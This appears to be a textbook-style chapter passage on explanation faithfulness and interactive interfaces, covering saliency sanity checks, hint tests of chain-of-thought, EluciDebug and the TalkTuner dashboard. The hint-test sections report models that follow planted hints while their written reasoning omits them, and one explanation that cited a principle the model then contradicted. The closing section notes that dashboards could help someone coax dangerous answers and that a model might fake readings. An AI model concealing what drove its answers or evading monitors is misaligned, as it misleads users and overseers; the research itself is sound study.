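User ratings can't establish whether an explanation is faithful to how a model reached its answer. No one can look this up directly for a large neural network, so researchers change the model or its input and check whether the explanation responds as it should.

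### Randomising a model's weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test that soon became standard. Saliency maps are feature attributions for images, displayed as a picture in which the important pixels stand out. The test destroys what the network has learned and looks at whether the map changes:

1. Produce a map for an image, such as a photograph of a bird, with the trained network.
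2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and produce the map again.
3. Do the same for the next layer down, and continue until no learned weights remain.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

Fully randomising a network's weights removes everything it learned about birds, so if its saliency map still matches the original, the map can't have depended on that learning.

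Guided backpropagation, a popular method, failed because its maps hardly changed however much of the network the researchers randomised. They closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. People had probably trusted the maps because an outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation for the answer "bird". Two other methods, the plain gradient and GradCAM, passed. The plain gradient measures how much a small change in each pixel would alter the output, and GradCAM builds its map from one of the network's last layers.

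Some methods gave a mixed result, including one that multiplies the gradient by the brightness of each pixel. Four pixels are enough to show why. Two belong to a white digit and two to the black background, and the gradients are invented:

| | Background | Digit | Digit | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient, trained network | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Map, trained network | 0 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0 |
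| Gradient, random network | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.4 | 0.9 |
| Map, random network | 0 | −0.7 | −0.4 | 0 |

The background stays at zero whatever the network has learned, because anything multiplied by zero is zero, so both maps show the shape of the digit. If the display ignores minus signs, the two maps look almost the same, even though one pixel now counts against the answer instead of for it. With real images, Adebayo and colleagues found that the correlation between the signed values fell to about zero almost as soon as they began randomising, while the bird remained recognisable.

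In another version of the test, the researchers shuffled the labels among the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network could only guess on new images. If a method produces the same maps for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, those maps can't explain the relationship between images and labels. For example, if shuffling the diagnoses on a set of CT scans before training didn't change a map, the map couldn't show how the scans relate to disease.

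*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that sanity-check results depend on the task. If an image contains a single object on a plain background, a good saliency map and an edge detector will both highlight the object. The researchers therefore built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the checks on these images.

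Passing the randomisation test proves less than failing it. A useless method that turned a network's weights into a random pattern of dots would pass, because changing the weights would change the dots. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that randomisation greatly changed its maps and takes this as a sign that they show what the model sees, but the result supports only the weaker claim that the maps depend on the model.

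### Hints that written reasoning leaves out

Language models need a different test, because their explanations are text. Turpin and colleagues introduced one in 2023, and researchers have used variations of it since. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes the usual steps:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Choose a wrong option and ask again with a hint that favours it, such as "A Stanford professor who is an expert in biology believes the answer is C."
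3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to C.
4. Check whether its written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

If a model switches its answer to C 40 times and its reasoning acknowledges the hint in 10 of those cases, its acknowledgment rate is 25%. In the other 30, its reasoning reaches C some other way. Maria's assistant would fail the test if a colleague's remark in the email thread made it change the date but its reasoning mentioned only her calendar.

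Turpin and colleagues found that hints of this kind regularly changed models' answers without appearing in the written reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two models trained to reason at length. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chen and colleagues also trained models in a setting that rewarded using a hint. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned them in under 2% of cases.

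Young repeated the test with 498 questions on 12 models whose weights are publicly available. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. They acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often than smaller ones.

These rates don't show that written reasoning has become more faithful since 2025. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues, and suggests three reasons: more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a different standard for what counts as acknowledgement. The last of these matters a great deal, as two ways of scoring the same answers show:

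| Hint | Judged by one language model | Keywords first, then a panel of three models |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's data tags | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer that the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The keyword search accepted any mention of the hint, while the single judge, Claude Sonnet 4, had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. For example, a model may write that a professor favours C, work through the problem as if to check, and then arrive at C. The keyword search would accept this because it mentions the professor, even without stating that the professor's opinion changed the answer. Young didn't compare either method with human judgements, so neither method's results are clearly correct.

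The test also can't show that the hint caused a particular switch. Young asked each question only once without a hint, and a model with inconsistent answers might have switched anyway. Such cases would count as concealment even though the hint hadn't affected the answer.

Users usually see less than the researchers examined. A rough keyword count found mentions of the hint in the models' reasoning in about 87.5% of cases, but in their final answers in only 28.6%. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes this as suppression, though a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning regardless of its content. Either way, a person who reads only the answer often won't find out about the hint.

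### Unfaithful or incomplete

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that the hint test confuses incomplete accounts with false ones. A neural network spreads its computation over a vast number of small steps, and any readable account has to leave most of them out, so an account may omit the hint without being false.

The researchers ran the hint test on three small models, which failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of cases. They then applied two other tests to those failures. The first replaces all the written reasoning with three dots. If the answer changes, the model was using the text. In many settings, more than 20% of the supposedly unfaithful reasoning passed this test, and in one setting 60% did. The second test alters the model so that it "unlearns" a single step of the reasoning, and checks whether the answer changes. For one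 model, it changed in at least half of the cases they could test.

These results show that the text often contributes to the answer, but not that it truthfully describes how the model reached that answer. Suppose a model follows the professor's hint and then writes a page of invented biology that leads to C. Deleting the page might well change the answer, so the reasoning would pass the test, but it would still mislead a reader about why the model chose C.

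Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question many times. They argue that if a model leaves the hint out only for brevity, some of its attempts should include it. One model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor's hint at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference for hints in data tags or visual marks.

A high figure over 16 attempts is compatible with a low one for each. If a model mentions the hint in one attempt out of eight, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is

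1 − (7/8)¹⁶ ≈ 0.88

Maria reads one answer, so she would have a one-in-eight chance of learning about the hint. The repeated attempts are still useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a model can report a hint.

### Whether explanations help predict a model

A third approach asks what a reader can learn from an explanation, even if it is incomplete. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. After a model had answered and explained its answer, a second model predicted what the first would say about a similar patient who differed in one or two respects. It made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

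(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 0.30. An explanation that made predictions worse would have a negative score.

All 18 models had positive scores, from 0.11 to about 0.37. Their own explanations were also more helpful than those that other models, even stronger ones, wrote for the same answers. Mayne and colleagues conclude that a model has some knowledge of itself that an outsider lacks.

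But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five models making predictions got the answer wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the reasonable-sounding principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, which contradicted that principle.

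The readers in this experiment were language models, which will read every explanation with the same care, so people may gain less from the explanations. Researchers also disagree about what such a test measures. Mayne and colleagues call it faithfulness, while *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), which uses human readers as well as models, treats it as a measure of usefulness. Either way, people who can predict a system may still miss its mistakes, as the apartment experiments showed.

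### When an incomplete explanation is enough

Tests of faithfulness compare an explanation with the model, and tests with users compare people's decisions with the right answers. An explanation can pass one and fail the other, as four possible explanations of the lunch proposal show:

| Explanation | Is it faithful? | Does it help Maria catch a wrong date? |
|---|---|---|
| A complete list of the model's weights | Yes | No |
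| Accurate scores for each word | Roughly | Rarely |
| An invented reason, such as "Daniel prefers Thursdays" | No | No, and it may reassure her |
| Daniel's sentence about Thursday, found by a separate search after the model had decided | No | Yes |

The search in the last row played no part in the model's decision, so the quotation would fail any test of faithfulness. It is still the most useful of the four to Maria because she can use it to verify the answer, which is Fok and Weld's test. Written reasoning that omits a hint can pass the same test. For example, if every step of a proof is valid, the theorem holds regardless of what prompted the model to look for the proof.

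The argument works only when the person can check the answer independently of the model. Loan applicants usually can't, because no one knows yet whether they would repay. Lipton points out that people can contest automatic decisions only if the explanation makes clear claims that they could show to be false. If a bank blames an applicant's debts when the model refused her because of her address, she can check the debt figure but won't know to dispute the use of her address. Engineers looking for a phone signature or a spike at age 38 also need the model's actual reasons, because they can't repair a fault that the explanation leaves out.

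## Interfaces that let people inspect and correct a model

An engineer who finds that Maria's assistant relies on the signature "Sent from my phone" can retrain the model, but Maria can't, even if the panel shows her the same word scores. An interface that follows Horvitz's principles would let her refine a result, such as a draft appointment, but the assistant would make the same mistake on the next message sent from someone's phone. Some researchers have built interfaces that let people correct the model itself, often by changing the explanation on the screen.

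### Learning from corrections

Biochemists who wanted to group proteins by structure once had to work through machine learning specialists. They would review a grouping, point out proteins that didn't belong together, and wait until the next meeting for a new version. *Power to the People*, by Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, contrasts this with interactive machine learning, in which a model updates immediately after each correction and changes only slightly, in one respect, each time. In Crayons, an image tool from 2003, a person painted over parts of a picture to mark them as foreground or background, saw the program's new outline, and added strokes where it was wrong.

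People often want to do more than mark outputs as right or wrong. In one study that Amershi and colleagues review, participants saw paper mock-ups explaining how a program had sorted email and could respond however they liked. They suggested new words for the program to use and different weights for the words it already used. A tool called ManiMatrix let people choose which errors a classifier should avoid most. In effect, they were adjusting the utilities in Horvitz's theory without assigning numbers to them.

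Controls for correcting a model can be hard to use. Most people who tried an email classifier with adjustable word weights made it more accurate, but they struggled to choose which of the thousands of words to adjust. They also had trouble understanding why changing one word's weight affected messages that seemed unrelated.

### How much of the model to explain

To correct a model, a person needs some idea of how it works. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) distinguished the soundness of an explanation from its completeness. An explanation is sound if what it says about the system is true, which is close to faithfulness, and complete if it covers everything the system does. For example, an explanation becomes less sound if it replaces a complicated model with one simple rule, and less complete if it lists only five of the 15 similar listeners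 behind a song recommendation.

A working recommender used 100 decision trees to choose songs for 17 participants, who listened to the songs and read explanations on paper. The soundest explanations showed a sample of these trees, while the least sound gave a single rule about one feature, such as loudness. The more complete explanations showed more of the listeners similar to the participant, the recommender's confidence and, in the fullest version, a chart of the whole process.

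| Soundness | Completeness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Three of the four best scores for understanding, and mostly high trust |
| Medium | Medium | Mostly low scores for understanding |
| High | Low | Some of the worst scores for understanding |
| Low | High | Second-best average understanding, but the lowest trust |

The researchers had expected the medium version to do best. They concluded that completeness mattered more than soundness, although very unsound explanations caused problems. One participant couldn't see why the system kept using loudness and ignoring everything else. People who saw the sample of trees tended to concentrate on that complicated sheet and neglect the others. Everyone assumed at some point that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, although one sheet listed all its inputs.

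With four or five people in each group, these differences are only suggestive. A researcher also asked participants after every song why the system had chosen it, in sessions of up to two hours. The short, partial explanations that Google and Apple recommend may still suit Maria better when she has five seconds to check a proposal, but a fuller explanation makes more sense when she wants to stop the assistant from repeating a mistake.

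### Correcting the weight of a word

The same group applied these ideas in EluciDebug, a prototype that looks like an email program and sorts messages into two folders. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues wanted users to be able to act directly on its explanations (*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, 2015). The program shows the words behind a message's predicted folder, with stronger evidence in larger type. It also charts how many messages each folder contains. In another panel, every word the classifier uses has a bar for each folder. Users can drag the bars, add or remove words, and undo any change. Arrows show how each change affects the program's predictions.

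The classifier is a type called naive Bayes. For each folder, it multiplies the folder's share of all messages by the probability of every known word in the new message. It estimates the probability of a word in a folder as

(p + F) / (Σp + ΣF)

F is the number of times the word occurs in that folder's messages. p is the number of imaginary occurrences added to F, normally one per word, so that a word that has never appeared in the folder doesn't get a probability of zero. The sums cover all the words the classifier uses. When a user drags a word's bar upwards, the program increases p for that word and folder.

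Suppose Maria uses this program and her "Meetings" and "Other" folders are the same size. A colleague sends "Report attached" from a phone, and the program files the message under "Meetings". Its vocabulary includes only two of the message's words. Maria drags the "Other" bar for "phone" upwards, which adds ten imaginary occurrences of the word to that folder. The counts here are invented and include the one usually added for each word.

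| | Meetings | Other, before | Other, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "phone" | 12/100 = 0.120 | 3/100 = 0.030 | 13/110 = 0.118 |
| Probability of "report" | 2/100 = 0.020 | 4/100 = 0.040 | 4/110 = 0.036 |
| Product | 0.0024 | 0.0012 | 0.0043 |

Before the correction, the probability of "Meetings" is 0.0024/(0.0024 + 0.0012), or 67%. Afterwards it is 36%, so the message moves to "Other". If Maria had only moved the message, each word would have gained one occurrence in "Other", and the program would still have given an identical message a 56% probability of "Meetings". Her correction also changes the figure for "report", which she didn't touch, because the larger total makes every other word in that folder slightly less probable. Side effects like this confused people in the earlier study.

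Maria's correction works because the bars show the numbers the classifier uses. If she were looking at a LIME explanation of a neural network, changing a weight in LIME's simple formula would not change the network.

### What 77 people achieved

Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people with little or no programming experience 30 minutes to improve a classifier that separated hockey messages from baseball messages. The classifier started with only ten labelled messages. Forty people used the full prototype, and the other 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only put messages in the right folder.

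| Average per person | Full prototype | Labelling only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Words added, removed or adjusted | 61 | Not possible |
| Score for understanding the classifier (of 24) | 15.8 | 10.4 |
| F1 score of the classifier they used | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 score if the classifier used every word | 0.87 | 0.94 |

People with the full prototype scored 52% higher on understanding than the other group. Most of the gain came from recognising words that affected the predictions but had no obvious link to the topic. However, only these participants had a sheet showing the important words during the test, so part of the gain may come from reading it. Few people in either group understood that folder size also affected the predictions, although the full prototype showed this for every message.

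The last row of the table comes from an analysis the researchers ran afterwards. EluciDebug started with only ten words to keep the explanation short. A classifier that used every word in the labelled messages did much better when trained on the second group's larger set of labels, so the gain in accuracy depended on limiting the classifier to what a person could read. Direct control over words is more useful when examples are scarce, such as when Maria wants to correct how the assistant handles "next Friday" but has received only two messages containing the phrase.

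### A dashboard for a chatbot

*The System Model and the User Model* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) proposed showing people part of a large language model's internal state, much as a dashboard shows a car's speed and fuel. Such a model has no short list of words that an interface could display with a bar for each. Viégas and Wattenberg conjectured that neural networks contain interpretable models of the world, and that two of these, the network's model of its user and its model of itself, would matter in most products.

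Viégas and Wattenberg inferred the user model from ChatGPT's behaviour in Portuguese, where a speaker often has to choose a gender for the person they address. In one conversation, the chatbot used masculine forms until the user mentioned wearing a dress, then switched to feminine ones. A display of the user model might therefore include the person's presumed age, gender and location, so that a 53-year-old in London could see if they were getting fashion advice meant for a teenager in Cleveland. A display of the system model might show whether the chatbot was writing fiction or fact. Viégas and Wattenberg also wanted a warning light for any sign that the system was judging the user negatively.

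They argued that even an unreliable display could help. On a Tesla's screen, nearby cars sometimes jump between lanes, which reminds the driver that the system's view of the road is imperfect. They presented the essay as speculative, and had not tested a dashboard on users or found specific evidence of such models in any large system.

### Reading and changing the model's guess

A year later, they and their collaborators built a working version called TalkTuner, described in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024). It displayed the apparent guesses that Llama 2 Chat 13B, an open model from Meta, made about a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The researchers read these guesses from the model's internal state rather than asking the model, because a chatbot's own account of its reasons is unreliable.

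To get these readings they trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict something from a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The steps were:

1. Have GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 write thousands of conversations in which the user has a known attribute, such as being an older adult.
2. After the user's last message, add the start of a sentence in the chatbot's voice: "I think the age of this user is".
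3. Record the activations at the last word, which in each layer of this model are 5,120 numbers.
4. Train a probe to predict the attribute from those numbers.

The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total, s, into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). For example, if a network had only two activations, 1 and 2, and the probe for "older adult" had weights 0.6 and −0.8, the total would be 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, which gives a probability of 0.27.

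Steering changes the activations while the model writes its answer:

new activations = old activations + N · v

The direction of the change is v, here the probe's own weights, and N is its strength. With N = 2, the activations become 2.2 and 0.4, the total rises to +1, and the probability rises to 0.73. The rest of the network then uses the changed activations, as if the conversation had come from an older user.

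TalkTuner took its steering directions from a second set of probes, trained on the end of the user's message without the added sentence. These probes were slightly less accurate for reading but better for changing answers. The bar on the dashboard and the button beside it therefore use different directions in the network, although they have the same label.

To test the steering, Chen and colleagues asked the model 30 questions for each attribute. They steered it towards opposite values of the attribute as it answered questions such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the values in 93% to 100% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing.

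### What users found

Nineteen people, mostly students or researchers, used TalkTuner to get advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the age, gender and education that TalkTuner displayed matched what participants reported about themselves 78% of the time on average. Over the whole conversation, accuracy was higher for men (70%) than for women (59%).

A dashboard reading that was wrong about the user could still be useful. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the model was treating him as a woman. This seemed to explain the suggestions, so he knew what to correct.

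Nearly half of the participants found biased answers by changing the settings. When one of them set socioeconomic status to low, a ten-day itinerary for the Maldives shrank to eight days. Three people got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. Before the study, the researchers had seen the model suggest both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. Once they steered it towards low socioeconomic status, it answered that no direct flights existed. A user who saw only the second answer would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

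Participants said they trusted the chatbot more when its guesses about them were right, and finding stereotypes often reduced their trust. On seven-point scales, they rated their wish to see the user model at 6.1 and their wish to use the controls at 6.0. The study didn't measure whether the dashboard helped anyone make a better choice, and its participants were a small, highly educated group who had all used chatbots before. The study shows that people can find faults the designers hadn't expected if they can change one setting and compare the answers.

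### Whether the label fits

A "gender" label on a dashboard implies that the model has an internal estimate of the user's gender. Chen and colleagues' probes reached 94% to 98% accuracy on held-out conversations, but *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) shows that this is weak evidence of such an estimate. Simple classifiers that used only the words and letter sequences of the same conversations, without a language model, predicted every attribute almost as well. The conversations had been generated with instructions to make the user's attribute show, so the text was full of clues. The model may still have such an estimate, but testing for it would require conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

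The steering tests are separate evidence, since pushing the model along these directions changed its answers. But the team steered the model strongly, in ten layers at once, which may produce stereotypes that the model would rarely show in an ordinary conversation with a poorer user. The team also assumed that the four attributes were independent. Setting someone's status to low might also change the model's estimate of their education, and the dashboard's user couldn't tell which change had shortened the trip.

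Labels are even less certain when researchers don't choose the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, each active on only a small share of texts. A language model usually writes the features' labels. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) describes two checks. In the first, another language model uses the label to predict which texts will activate the feature. In the second, researchers steer with the feature and have a language model judge whether the output has moved towards the label. A feature could pass the first check and fail the second. Its label would then suit a gauge that shows how active the feature is, but not a slider that users move to change the output. Neither check tests whether people understand the label.

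### Later tools for people outside the field

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that displays of internal features could help auditors and ordinary users as well as engineers, for example by warning of an error during a chat. Researchers have since tested two prototypes of such displays with people who were not interpretability researchers.

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) worked with people designing a chatbot for emotional support. A designer may not realise that an instruction such as "be supportive" could make the chatbot flatter its users. To build a gauge for a trait such as empathy, the team had a small Llama model answer questions with instructions to be empathetic and with instructions to be detached. They averaged the model's activations for each set of answers and subtracted one average from the other, which gave a direction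 in the model's activations. The gauge measures how far the designer's instructions move the activations along that direction, and it can do so before anyone has chatted with the chatbot.

In an online experiment, participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse. But the researchers checked these judgements against the model's activations, so a participant marked wrong might still have been right about how the chatbot would behave. The display increased trust but didn't change how people revised their instructions.

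Writers can judge a control more easily because they can read what it does to their text. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) gives them sliders for revising drafts. A language model writes several versions of a text, the system finds the one to three directions in which the activations vary most, and a second model names them. The sliders might control warmth or length, and the interface shows sample text for each end and every word that changed. Moving a slider steers the activations. Writers can also type a request or define a new slider.

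Sixteen people used both DimSteer, which has sliders, and a version with only typed requests. They reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with the sliders, and about the same success. Fifteen of the 16 said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt. These self-reports don't show that the drafts were better, but they suggest that sliders can show people new options as well as let them make changes they already want.

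Mallavarapu and Gu call each slider an "interface hypothesis", because the label may be wrong or the slider may change several qualities at once. If the "warmth" slider also makes a letter longer, the writer can see this and reset it. The same fault matters more when the reader can't check the result, as with the missing flights to Hawaii.

### Privacy and misuse

Showing people a model's guesses about them raises privacy concerns that a warmth slider does not. Seven of TalkTuner's 19 users had such concerns, and some feared that advertisers would use the information. Privacy also led others to value the display, since the model might be making these guesses even when no one could see them. One participant said they would rather see the user model and adjust it than have it stay invisible.

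Correcting the display can be unpleasant. One participant pointed out that someone with little money might not want to set their own status to "low" to get suitable advice. A product could let people switch off an attribute instead, but the model might then infer it again from the next message.

In a later article, *Dashboards for AI*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) consider how people could use a dashboard to do harm. Someone trying to get dangerous answers from a chatbot could watch the gauges and learn which messages bring it closer to complying. Viégas and Wattenberg think the benefits outweigh this risk. They compare the dashboard to a speedometer, which may tempt drivers to see how fast a car can go but still makes driving safer. They also ask whether a model that was trying to harm people could learn to produce misleading readings, and leave the question to further research.
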